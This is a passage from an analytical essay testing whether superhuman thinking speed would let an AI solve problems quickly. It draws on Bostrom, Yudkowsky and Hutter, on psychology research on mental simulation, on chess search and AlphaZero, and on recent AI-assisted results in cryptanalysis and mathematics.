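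Bostrom then describes how the world would look to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. A friend drops a teacup, and the mind watches it sink towards the carpet "over the course of several hours". This figure is too high. A cup that falls 75 centimetres, the height of an ordinary table, lands after about 0.4 seconds, which the mind would experience as about 65 minutes. For the fall to seem to last three hours, the cup would have to drop nearly six metres.

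The slip doesn't affect Bostrom's point that the world would seem very slow, but his next detail bears on the speed claim. He has the mind read a couple of scientific papers, take a nap and order a replacement cup before the old one lands. If the shop's web page takes half a second to load, the mind waits 83 minutes for it, and the old cup lands first. The mind could read papers it had already downloaded, because that needs only its own time, but ordering a cup also depends on somebody else's computer.

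Even signals at the speed of light would seem slow to a mind a million times as fast as a person. In one second of the mind's time, light would travel 300 metres, slightly less than sound travels through air in an ordinary second. A message to the far side of the Earth would take more than 18 hours of the mind's time to arrive. This helps explain why *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a very fast mind might cope better if it were tiny or lived in a virtual world. A group of such minds spread over several continents would also have to wait hours, in their own time, for each other's replies.

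### Two subjective years

The discussion so far has assumed that the mind runs at a fixed speed. Yudkowsky argued early on that its speed would keep increasing, faster and faster. The argument comes from "Staring Into The Singularity", a web page he announced in *Sites* (1996). *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes the argument.

Yudkowsky starts from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. He then supposes that each doubling really depends on two years of researchers' work. If the researchers are AIs that run on the computers they improve, each doubling lets them do their next two years of work in half the time. Two years after AIs match people, their speed doubles. The next doubling takes one year by the calendar, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The whole infinite series of doublings takes

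2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The first *n* doublings take 4 × (1 − 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>) years. The tenth doubling makes the AIs about a thousand times as fast as at the start, a day and a half before the end of the fourth year. The twentieth makes them a million times as fast, two minutes before the end. Both Hutter and Yudkowsky accept that physics would eventually stop the process.

The argument tacitly assumes that only thinking takes time, but engineers also have to build chip factories, make the chips and test them. Yudkowsky made this assumption explicit when he reworked the argument in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He supposed that the whole economy ran on its own chips, and that robotics gave the researchers sensors and manipulators that sped up along with them.

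He also explained why the history of computing cannot show whether doublings depend on the calendar or on researchers' time. Human brains, eyes and hands have always worked at the same speed, so two years of research has always taken two calendar years.

The result depends heavily on the premise. Suppose each doubling needs one year of thinking and one year of building and testing, and only the thinking speeds up. The first doubling still takes two years and the second takes a year and a half, but none takes less than a year. Twenty doublings then take 22 years instead of four. If building and testing make up only a tenth of the original two years, or about ten weeks, twenty doublings take 7.6 years. Speed would still grow very fast, and fast thinkers might well find quicker ways to build things. But with a fixed time for building and testing, the infinite series of doublings never ends,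 instead of ending after four years.

Yudkowsky's 2008 post contrasts researchers who use fast computers with researchers who run on them. He guessed that if Intel's engineers suddenly received computers from ten years in the future, their next generation of chips might take 17 months instead of 18. A commenter objected that engineers could not simulate modern chip designs on old hardware. Yudkowsky calculated that if the engineers were themselves software, running on chips six doublings ahead would make everything they did 64 times as fast, assuming their hands and factories sped up too. He called this scenario unrealistic, and less interesting than one with smarter minds.

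### Speeding up the thinker, the world or both

Hutter's paper describes the effect of extra speed more generally. In its model, an agent acts and an environment responds with observations, and either or both can run faster.

If a mind and its environment speed up by the same factor, nothing changes between them. People in a simulated world would not notice that someone had moved it to a faster computer unless they could observe the outside world, which would seem to slow down. Proving a theorem is close to this case, because the program's environment is mostly a proof checker, which can run on the same fast hardware. The program proposes and checks steps as before, and anyone waiting for the proof gets it sooner by the full factor.

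If only the agent speeds up, it can reason for longer about each observation but receives fewer observations in each hour of its own time. For example, a robot might be looking for a cup in an unfamiliar kitchen, using a camera that supplies 30 images a second. If it thinks at 10,000 times human speed, it gets a new image every five and a half minutes of its own time. It can study each image closely and work out which cupboard probably holds the cups, but to check, it has to wait for its arm to open the door. Hutter suspected, but was not sure, that limited information restricts what an agent can do, however long it thinks.

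The robot still receives 30 images per second of real time, and it now makes better use of them. Observations become scarce only relative to the time it has to think about them. So extra speed should not make the robot worse at making coffee, but it helps less as more of the job consists of waiting.

Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing down the agent. Hutter gives the example of a person whose colleagues are slow to answer. If they answered faster, this person would get more done and have more information for each decision, but less time to think it over. A very fast mind would have the opposite problem, because nearly everyone it dealt with would answer too slowly.

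Extra thinking time also helps less with some problems than with others. As Hutter notes, noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy, and a player who already follows it gains nothing by thinking faster. Chess leaves more room for improvement, but a chart from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy shows that the best programs' ratings rose in nearly a straight line for over 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. So each equal gain in rating required multiplying the resources. Hutter adds that many AI algorithms keep improving their answers with more time, but that in realistic learning problems they tend to level off before reaching the best one.

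### How fast current models are

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives a speed of 103 tokens a second for Anthropic's leading public model, released in November 2026. At about three-quarters of an English word per token, that is 77 words a second. People speak about two and a half words a second and read about four, so the model writes roughly 30 times as fast as a person talks and 20 times as fast as a person reads. Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71 tokens a second.

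These speeds are far below 10,000 times human speed. Models read much faster than they write, and Genewein and colleagues say that they can take in several books in seconds, which already matches Bostrom's figure. Reading is faster because a model can process all the words of an existing text in parallel, whereas it has to write words one at a time, since each depends on the words before it.

Comparing words per second leaves out how many words a problem takes. Claude Fable 5.2 works through a problem in writing before it answers, so its answer starts after nearly four minutes. In Artificial Analysis's tests it averages 44 minutes per task, against a median of 13 minutes for comparable models. At full speed, it could write 200,000 words in 44 minutes. It would be less than three times as fast as a person who could do the same task in two hours, but more than 50 times as fast as one who needed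 a 40-hour week. The comparison also equates the speed of human thought with the speed of speech, although people do a lot of thinking that they never put into words.

Models finish some problems far faster than their writing speed would suggest. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Someone working at a thirtieth of that speed would need 900 hours, or about five months of full-time work, but mathematicians had expected the job to take them years. The rest of the speedup must come from advantages other than writing speed, such as working in parallel or not having to stop and look things up.

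Anthropic also sells a fast mode, in which the model generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price per token. At top speed, this costs five times as much per minute, so the same money could run five copies at normal speed. Together, those copies would write twice as much as the fast one, which makes them the better buy for work that divides into independent parts, such as testing five possible drugs against the same data. The fast mode might be the better buy for a long proof in which every step depends on the last.

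## Imagination and simulation in human reasoning

Premise 3 of the speed claim is that solving a problem consists largely of trying out possibilities in a model. Vernor Vinge thought people already solved problems this way, by running "what if's" in their heads. Psychologists have looked for these simulations for more than fifty years, mostly by giving people small physical problems, such as judging whether a pile of blocks will fall over.

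### The small-scale model

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the idea its best-known form in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He divided thinking into three steps. A person translates some outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and then translates the result back into an outside process. An engineer who designs a bridge this way can find out whether it will bear a train without building several bridges and driving trains over them.

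Craik pointed out that machines could do the same. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys and levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations as tides do, so it could forecast the water level. Craik called such a device a model because it worked in the same way as the original in the respects that mattered at the time. People use models because they are cheaper, quicker or more convenient than the real thing, and he suggested that brains contain them for the same reasons. An animal with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head could try out several actions, choose the best one and deal with dangers before they arrived.

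Craik offered this as a hypothesis and admitted that the evidence from anatomy was scanty. His definition of a model is broad enough to include a formula that gives the right water level in a single calculation, although nobody runs it forward step by step. *What are mental models?* traces the idea of mental models back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and adds that Craik thought human reasoning relied on verbal rules. So someone can agree with Craik that the mind contains models and still doubt that people solve many problems by simulation.

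### Turning shapes in the mind

Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found a way to time something that looked like simulation. For *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971), they showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled elbows. Half of the pairs showed the same object in two positions. The other half showed an object and its mirror image, so that nobody could tell them apart by spotting a distinctive part. People pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", as quickly as they could without making mistakes, and got about 97% right.

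The time eight people took to recognise that two drawings showed the same object rose linearly with the angle between the objects. It was about one second when the objects were at the same angle and four to six seconds, depending on the person, when they were 180 degrees apart. On average, people took one more second for about every 60 degrees. Rotations in depth took no longer than rotations in the plane of the page, although they change the drawing much more. All eight people said that they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other.

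If people simulate a rotation at a steady speed, twice the angle should take twice the extra time, and it did. But other processes could also produce the same pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some researchers argued that people compare the shapes part by part instead of turning the whole image. Others doubted that the task involved imagery at all, since nobody had told the subjects to use it.

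Even if the subjects' own account is right, they imagined the turn slowly. Half a turn at 60 degrees a second takes three seconds, and most people could turn over a real block in less. Imagining the turn saves them from having to make a block, but it isn't faster than turning one. Vinge's figure of "thousands of times" compared human thought with natural selection, which is much slower than turning a block by hand.

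### Will this tower fall?

*Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposed that people understand scenes more complicated than one rigid shape turning by using an "intuitive physics engine", which works like the software that moves objects in a video game. The engine starts from a rough estimate of where everything is, applies simple physical rules over a short interval, and repeats this step. Because the estimate is uncertain, the engine runs several times from slightly different starting positions, and the share of runs with a given outcome gives the chance of that outcome.

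To test this, the researchers showed 13 people 60 computer-drawn towers of ten blocks and asked them to rate, from one to seven, whether each would fall. They then gave the towers to a program that shifted each block at random, typically by about a fifth of the length of its shorter side, added a force like a light tap, and let gravity act. They chose the sizes of the shift and the tap to best fit people's ratings. The share of blocks that fell in the program's runs correlated at 0.92 with the average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

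A simulation that started from the blocks' exact positions scored only 0.64, because people were right about only 66% of the towers. One tower was stable, but almost any small shift would bring it down. The noisy program predicted that it would almost certainly fall, and people rated it among the least stable.

With the same settings, the program also predicted which way people expected the towers to fall, to within 45 degrees for 89% of the towers. It did well again when some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, and when people had to guess which blocks a bump would knock off a table. A rival method that used only visible features, such as the height of the tower, did worse in every experiment.

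People's ratings of whether a tower of blocks would fall varied about as much as they would if each rating came from three to seven simulation runs. A fast machine could do a million. If the true chance of an outcome is 50%, an estimate from five runs is typically off by 22 percentage points, and an estimate from a million runs by a twentieth of a point. But if the machine measures the blocks no more accurately than people see them, it will predict with extreme confidence that a delicately balanced tower will fall when the tower will actually stand. More accurate measurements of the blocks would improve its prediction more than extra runs would.

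Extra simulation runs do help with rare events. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*, by the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus, describes someone standing below a scaffold on which a tool is precariously balanced. Suppose the tool would hit this person in 1% of cases. Seven runs would have a 93% chance of missing the danger, while a thousand runs would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance. A machine fast enough to do a thousand runs would therefore be much more likely to detect the danger, as long as its model was roughly right about the 1%.

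### An eel in a tank

Davis and Marcus used the scaffold as an argument against relying on simulation, and also argued that people answer many physical questions without simulating anything. For example, everyone knows that an eel in a closed fish tank will still be there in an hour. To work this out by simulation, a person would have to know how eels swim, imagine many paths the eel might take, and check that each one ended inside the tank. It is much easier to apply the rule that things in a closed container stay there.

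The rule works for containers of any shape, as long as the contents cannot escape through a hole, soak through the material or break it. It doesn't apply to a gorilla in a balsa-wood cage, for example. It also works when nobody knows what happened to the container. Suppose an airline loses a locked suitcase, which turns up three days later in the wrong city, still locked. Its owner can be sure that the shirt packed in it is still there. A simulation would need a complete description of the suitcase and of everything that happened to it on the way.

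*The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) describes an experiment in which people took a shortcut of this kind. They watched a ball bounce around a table and guessed whether it would reach a red or a green target first. The timing of their guesses mostly fitted a noisy simulation. But in some layouts, the ball would reach the same target first whatever path it took, and people saw the answer much sooner than the simulation predicted.

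Davis and Marcus also argue that people make too many mistakes for their reasoning to be a simulation with correct physics. In one study, people drew the path a pendulum's weight would take after someone cut the string. Their drawings were often not even roughly right. They did much better when they had to place a bucket to catch the weight, although a single physics engine should work for both tasks.

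Even when people picture an outcome, they may have used other reasoning first. Davis and Marcus discuss a groom who considers telling a risqué joke in his wedding toast, pictures his bride's look of horror and changes his mind. To picture that look, he must already have inferred that she would be horrified.

None of this shows that a machine would be slow. A rule takes less work than a simulation, so a machine with the right rules could answer even sooner than one that simulates. But its speed would then come from knowing the rule and seeing that it applies, whereas premise 3 requires it to come from trying out possibilities.

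### One ball at a time

Defenders of mental simulation accept that it is approximate. *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) replies to the argument that people's errors are evidence against simulation. It points out that engineers' simulations also rely on approximations and workarounds, so people's probably do too. If so, a person who makes mistakes may still be simulating.

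People may also simulate only part of a scene. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that adds objects to its model only as it needs them. The simulation so far determines where the program looks next, and the program adds any relevant object it finds there before continuing. It makes useful predictions while leaving out most of the objects in a scene.

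Other experiments suggest that people have little choice but to be selective. *The capacity limits of mental simulation* describes nine experiments in which 313 people watched moving objects and then continued the motion in their minds up to a set point. With one object, their estimates were close to correct. With two, their answers best fitted a model in which they moved one object at a time. The published version, *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025), concludes that one object at a time is probably the limit for imagined movement in general. Harvard's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025) reports that the result surprised the researchers.

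If people can move only one imagined object at a time, the physics engine in its original form is a doubtful model of how they reason. When a tower of ten blocks collapses, many blocks move at once and push against one another, and the program that matched people's ratings calculates all these movements together. People would have to reach similar answers in some other way, perhaps by treating the tower as one or two lumps.

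Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, report further evidence from their own experiments. People often failed to notice when one or two objects out of ten appeared or vanished. They also sometimes judged that two events were more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all. Counting simulation runs could never produce that answer, because every run in which both events happen also counts as a run in which each one happens.

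Many researchers now expect that people combine simulation with other methods. *Chain of Time* (2025) describes mental simulation as just one component of physical reasoning, and *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (2026) suggests that people use rules where they can to save the effort of simulating. The studies concern falling blocks and bouncing balls, which should suit simulation better than most problems do. If people often solve even these problems without simulation, human problem solving in general is probably not mostly simulation.

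Premise 3 could still be true of machines. The limit of one moving object applies to people, but Davis and colleagues mention a computer simulation of a million red blood cells squeezing through capillaries. A machine that could run such programs could use simulation to solve some problems that people have to solve in other ways or cannot solve. But the claim that it would solve most problems this way needs separate evidence, because the human example does not provide it.

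### What imagining can teach

People who simulate can learn things they could not have said beforehand. Davis and Marcus describe a puzzle in which people have to say which of two glasses must tilt further before it pours. The glasses are the same height and filled with water to the same level, but one is narrow and the other wide. Of 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses, 19 got it wrong. People who imagined tilting them did much better.

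The narrow glass has to be tilted further before it pours. If the water is at least four centimetres deep and stops four centimetres below the rim, a glass eight centimetres wide starts to pour at 45 degrees and a glass four centimetres wide at 63 degrees. Few people know the geometry, but most people have poured a lot of drinks, and imagining the movement lets them use that experience. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* describes a similar result for friction. People made wrong predictions when they reasoned abstractly and correct ones when they imagined pushing the object.

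Scientists have used imagination in more ambitious ways. In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo attacked the view of Aristotle's followers that heavier bodies fall faster. Suppose a large stone falls at a speed of eight and a small one at four, and someone ties them together. The small stone should hold the large one back, so the pair should fall at less than eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so it should fall at more than eight. It cannot do both, and Galileo concluded that the two stones fall at the same speed.

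He seems to have learned something about nature without dropping anything. The philosopher James Robert Brown, in *The Laboratory of the Mind* (1991), thought that in a few such cases the mind grasps a law of nature directly, much as some philosophers think mathematicians grasp facts about numbers. John Norton disagreed in *Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought They Were?* (1996). He thought that a thought experiment is an argument with picturesque details, and that it supports its conclusion only as well as the argument does. In his view, thought can draw out what people have learned from experience, but it has no other source of information about the world.

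It is possible to write out an argument for Galileo's conclusion with no stones in it. Assume first that the speed at which a body falls depends only on its weight, and call the speed for weight *W* *v*(*W*). Assume also that when two bodies are tied together, the pair falls no faster than the faster one and no slower than the slower one. Two bodies of weight *W* each fall at *v*(*W*), so the pair must do so too, and

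*v*(2*W*) = *v*(*W*).

Tying on a third body of the same weight gives *v*(3*W*) = *v*(*W*), and the same holds for any number of bodies. Any two bodies whose weights are whole-number multiples of the same small weight therefore fall at the same speed.

Tamar Gendler, in *Galileo and the Indispensability of Scientific Thought Experiment* (1998), argued that such reconstructions miss part of what the example does. A stubborn Aristotelian could escape the contradiction by saying that two stones tied together are neither quite one body nor quite two, and so have no definite natural speed. This is logically possible, but hard to believe when one pictures the stones. Gendler thought that people who imagine the stones draw on unarticulated experience of objects, which gives them a reason to reject the escape.

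Norton could answer that the experience is another premise, which the reader has supplied without noticing. The puzzle of the two glasses suggests that both are partly right. For many people, picturing the glasses may be the only practical way to draw on what they know about pouring, but that knowledge is still no more reliable than the experience it came from.

The argument about falling bodies is valid, but its conclusion is false in ordinary air. A crumpled sheet of paper lands before a flat one of the same weight, so speed does not depend only on weight. Galileo attributed such differences to the air, and his conclusion does hold in a vacuum. But someone who left the air out of the imagined scene could have repeated the thought experiment indefinitely without discovering that air mattered. This is awkward for Brown's view, because a mind that saw the law directly should also have seen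 where it applied.

Simulation has the same limitation. Running a model can reveal a great deal that its owner did not know, but only by working out what the model already implies. It cannot by itself show that the model is wrong about the world.

A simulation may not even show that the ideas behind its model conflict. A programmer could write a simulator in which speed is proportional to weight, as Aristotle's followers believed, and treat the tied stones as a single body. The program would give a speed of 12. If the programmer treated them as two bodies tugging at each other, it would give a speed between 4 and 8. Both programs would run without an error, and the contradiction would appear only if someone compared their results.

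A simulation can sometimes show where its predictions are uncertain. If a tower stays up in half of the runs, measuring the blocks more carefully is worthwhile. But the delicately balanced tower fell in nearly every run, so the results did not reveal a mistake.

People can also leave out something they know well. Davis and Marcus quote the psychologist Rebecca Lawson, a regular scuba diver, who once offered to fetch weight belts for herself and two friends from a boat. She put on her own belt, took one in each hand, slipped into the water and sank to the bottom. Lawson knew that the belts were heavy and that her own left her barely able to float, but she did not put those facts together until she was in the harbour and had to drop the spare belts to save herself.

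This limitation matters very little for a theorem, because the answer depends only on the axioms and rules that the model already contains. But someone planning to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen can imagine cups in every cupboard and still has to open one to find them. If a model of the human body leaves out an enzyme that turns a certain drug into a poison, repeating the simulation will not reveal the danger, however many times it is run.

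## Search where the rules are known

The rules of chess determine everything that can happen on the board, so a program that contains them has a perfect model of the game. The same is true of formal proofs and of many questions about codes and algorithms. Premise 4 of the speed claim, that the model matches the world, holds automatically for these problems, which makes them the most favourable case for the claim.

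### Looking ahead in a game

A chess program can look ahead by tree search. It lists every legal move in the current position, then every legal reply to each of those moves, and so on to a set depth. It scores each final position, for example by counting the pieces each side has left. It then works backwards, assuming that it will choose the highest-scoring branch on its own turns and that its opponent will choose the lowest-scoring branch on theirs.

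Suppose the program can play A or B, and its opponent has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to scores of +3 and −5, and the replies to B lead to +1 and 0. The opponent would choose the reply with the lower score, so A is worth −5 and B is worth 0. The program therefore plays B.

Search is difficult because the number of lines of play grows exponentially with their length. With *b* choices at every move, there are *b*<sup>*d*</sup> lines of *d* moves. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, which gives 1,225 lines of two moves, 1.5 million lines of four and 2.3 trillion lines of eight.

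A machine that runs a million times faster can examine a million times as many lines in the same time. The number of extra moves it can look ahead is

log 1,000,000 / log 35 ≈ 3.9.

In Benjamin Kuipers's example, the same speed-up fits more than 8,000 years of thought into a weekend. In chess, it lets a machine search nearly four moves further ahead, or about two for each player.

Programs can skip many of the lines. In the example, a program that looked at B first would have a guaranteed score of at least 0. On finding the reply to A that scores −5, it could drop A without looking at the other reply. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. A program that always happened to look at the best move first would need to examine only about 3 million of the 2.3 trillion lines of eight moves, and a million-fold speed-up would then let it search nearly eight moves further instead of four. Programs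 can't rely on this best case, because they search in order to find the best move.

Even a rough way of picking out promising moves deepens a search more than a great deal of extra speed does. With 35 choices per move, a program that can examine a trillion lines can search nearly eight moves ahead. If it runs a million times faster, it can search between eleven and twelve. If it instead examines only three moves that seem promising in each position, it can search 25 moves ahead at its original speed, though it will miss any good move outside those three.

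The same is true of searching for proofs. With ten choices at each step, a blind search for a thirty-step proof is hopeless because there are 10<sup>30</sup> candidates. A heuristic that cut the ten choices to two would leave 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, which a machine that tried a billion a second could get through in about a second.

### AlphaZero

In 2017, the AI company DeepMind showed that its program AlphaZero could acquire this sense of direction from the rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave the full account in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018).

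AlphaZero contains a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Given a position, the network assigns each legal move a probability that estimates how promising the move is. It also predicts the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

The search consists of many walks down the tree. At each position on a walk, AlphaZero picks the move with the highest value of

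*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*).

*Q* is the average result the network has predicted so far after that move, and *P* is the probability the network gave the move. *N* is the number of earlier walks through the position, *n* is the number of those that took this move, and *c* is a constant. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high probability and few earlier walks. Suppose *c* is 1 and 100 walks have passed through a position. A move with a probability of 0.5 that 49 walks have taken gets a bonus of 0.1, and so does a move with a probability of 0.01 that none have taken. Early walks mostly take the more probable move, but the search eventually tries the other one.

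When a walk reaches a new position, the network predicts the game's result from there, and AlphaZero includes that prediction in the average for each move along the path. In training, AlphaZero made 800 walks before each move.

DeepMind's program trained by playing against itself, at first almost at random. It then adjusted its network so that the probability given to each move moved towards the share of the search's walks that had tried that move, and the predicted results moved towards the actual ones. The search improved on the network's estimates and the network learned to match the search, so the next search started from better estimates.

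DeepMind's AlphaZero trained for chess in nine hours by playing 44 million games against itself. At an hour a game, a person would need 5,000 years to play that many without a break. The games were simulated, so training never had to wait for anything in the outside world. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate them, and a single chip would have needed about five years.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training. Stockfish was a leading conventional program that scored positions using rules its programmers had written. In a match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million.

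That thousand-to-one ratio somewhat exaggerates the contrast. By the formula above, a thousand-fold advantage adds less than two moves of complete look-ahead, or less than four with perfect pruning, and AlphaZero did far more calculation on each position. But it won with a thousandth of the trials. Stockfish's developers applied that lesson in 2020 by adding a small neural network to score positions while keeping the program's very fast search.

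### Answers that a computer can check

The rules of chess determine who won a finished game, and proofs and codes can also be checked quickly and exactly. When the rules fully define the problem, building the model (B in the formula for simulation) takes little time because the rules are already written down, and checking the answer (C) can be a short calculation.

For proofs, the check often uses Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone writes the theorem and the proof in Lean, and a small core program accepts or rejects every step. Readers can then know that the theorem is true without trusting the author or following the argument, but they still have to read the theorem's statement, because Lean can't check whether it expresses what the author meant.

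A counterexample can be even easier to check. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. The conjecture was that whenever a set of polynomial formulas passes a certain test, other polynomial formulas can undo it. Any formulas that pass the test but turn two different inputs into the same output refute the conjecture. Finding such formulas took mathematicians decades, but a computer can confirm them with algebra.

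Researchers can test a code-breaking method by trying to break a code with it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on a weakened version of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The researchers can choose a key at random, run the attack without revealing the key, and see within hours whether the attack recovers it.

A computer can run an ordinary program on thousands of test inputs in seconds, but a program that passes every test may still fail on an input nobody thought to include. Programmers can avoid this by proving that the program meets a precise specification, as long as the specification describes what they want.

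### Two attacks at $100,000 each

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which confirms that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. Its designers, who included Léo Ducas, meant it to withstand future quantum computers (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard when Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified a much better attack. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June 2026 and published it in July.

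HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but they had not settled whether this was possible. Claude found such a symmetry. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of 67 million.

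The new attack has an expected running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores (The Hacker News, 2026). At the same rate per step, the old attack would take about 28,000 years. A server a million times as fast would still need ten days to run the old attack, so the new idea saves more time than the faster server would.

The person working with Claude knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Anthropic describes this person's help as project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas and choosing software. Several copies of Claude worked together and exchanged messages. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another kept at it and found a way to make it work, so the copies did not all get stuck on the same mistake even though they were identical.

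In a second project, Claude worked on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how much protection the full cipher gives. Claude found a way to attack the seven-round version without a step in which the attacker has to try 256 possibilities. Even with the extra calculation this requires, the new attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as the best earlier one. The project took about a week and also cost roughly $100,000.

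Claude wrote about a billion tokens during the AES project. At 103 tokens a second, the speed Artificial Analysis measured for a later Claude model, one copy would need 112 days to write that much, so most of the speed must have come from copies working at the same time.

No one can test the AES attack by running it, because it requires the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> messages of the attacker's choosing. Two researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. The search and the checking together took about five weeks, and would still have taken about four weeks if Claude had worked a million times faster.

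### A seed that came from a clock

The standards behind much of the internet's security include a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use to create digital signatures. Each curve comes from a "seed", a string of 20 bytes. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where it got them. Some people suspected that the agency had picked them to produce curves it could break. The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had generated the seeds from a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the wording.

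In October 2026 an Anthropic employee put the question to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke. Claude answered it in under 30 minutes, according to Faridi (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. Human Coders News' *Claude retrouve l'origine des seeds des courbes NIST utilisées par ECDSA* (2026) explains that Claude recognized a common random number generator from a pattern in the leading bits of the seeds. Claude then used lattice reduction, a standard mathematical technique, to work out the generator's internal state.

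The NSA had started the generator from the computer's clock. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, describes the method in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The generator produces one byte at a time, and a program tries each batch of 20 bytes as a seed until one gives a valid curve. To check the answer, Valsorda wrote a program that follows this method, and it produces the published seeds. The match can't be a coincidence, because a random 20-byte string has a one in 2<sup>160</sup> chance of matching a particular seed.

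Anyone who had guessed the recipe could have confirmed it by brute force. There are 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and each of the seeds Valsorda lists appears among the first 7,026 batches after its starting time. Trying that many batches for every second of both years takes about nine trillion steps, or two and a half hours at a billion steps a second. The people who tried jokes failed because they were searching among sentences and the answer was not a sentence, not because they lacked computing power. Leaving the joke out of the question may have helped Claude, although it might have found the pattern anyway.

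The recipe produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for which ones the NSA left out. A bug in the 1997 software is one possibility. Perhaps no amount of computing can answer this question, because it is about what somebody did.

### Nine quarters

The seeds had a definite answer that was easy to recognise. Other problems require proving that something is impossible, which no number of examples can do. A recent case involves multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers.

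The obvious way to multiply two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about *n*<sup>2.81</sup>. Mathematicians then looked for the lowest possible power, called the exponent of matrix multiplication. It has to be at least 2, because the answer contains *n*<sup>2</sup> numbers, and many expected it to be exactly 2. By 2024, the best known method had a power of about 2.371.

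OpenAI's system settled the exponent of matrix multiplication in the autumn of 2026. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) gives the dates of the announcements. In late September OpenAI reported a method with an exponent below 2.258, and on October 2 one with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. On November 24 it released a 111-page proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. The last two announcements came within eight weeks of each other, but their dates don't show how long the system worked on either result.

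The November proof works by contradiction. If a method beat 9/4 by some fixed margin, using it repeatedly would shrink a kind of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. A separate argument shows that these networks can't be smaller than a certain size. Enough repetitions would take them below that size, so no such method exists.

A machine could have tried multiplication methods forever without learning this, because there are infinitely many and the next one might always be better. The proof rules them all out at once. A defender of premise 3 can reply that the machine was searching among proofs, not methods, and that a proof is finite. This is fair, but the steps of such a search are ideas about how multiplication relates to other problems, which is very different from running a model of multiplication forward.

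OpenAI's Lean formalisation of the exponent covers methods that add, subtract and multiply but do not divide. Maier points out that this makes little difference, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not improve the exponent when the numbers come from an infinite system such as the fractions.

Soon after the October result, Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and other mathematicians extended the result to further number systems. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) had appeared by October 27. On the way to its main result, the November paper proves that the work needed to test whether all the items in a list are different grows faster than the length of the list. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this answered a question from the 1970s and that nobody at OpenAI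 noticed until two outside mathematicians read the proof. Somebody still has to see why a statement is interesting, even when Lean can confirm that it follows from the axioms.

### Trying out moves and trying out ideas

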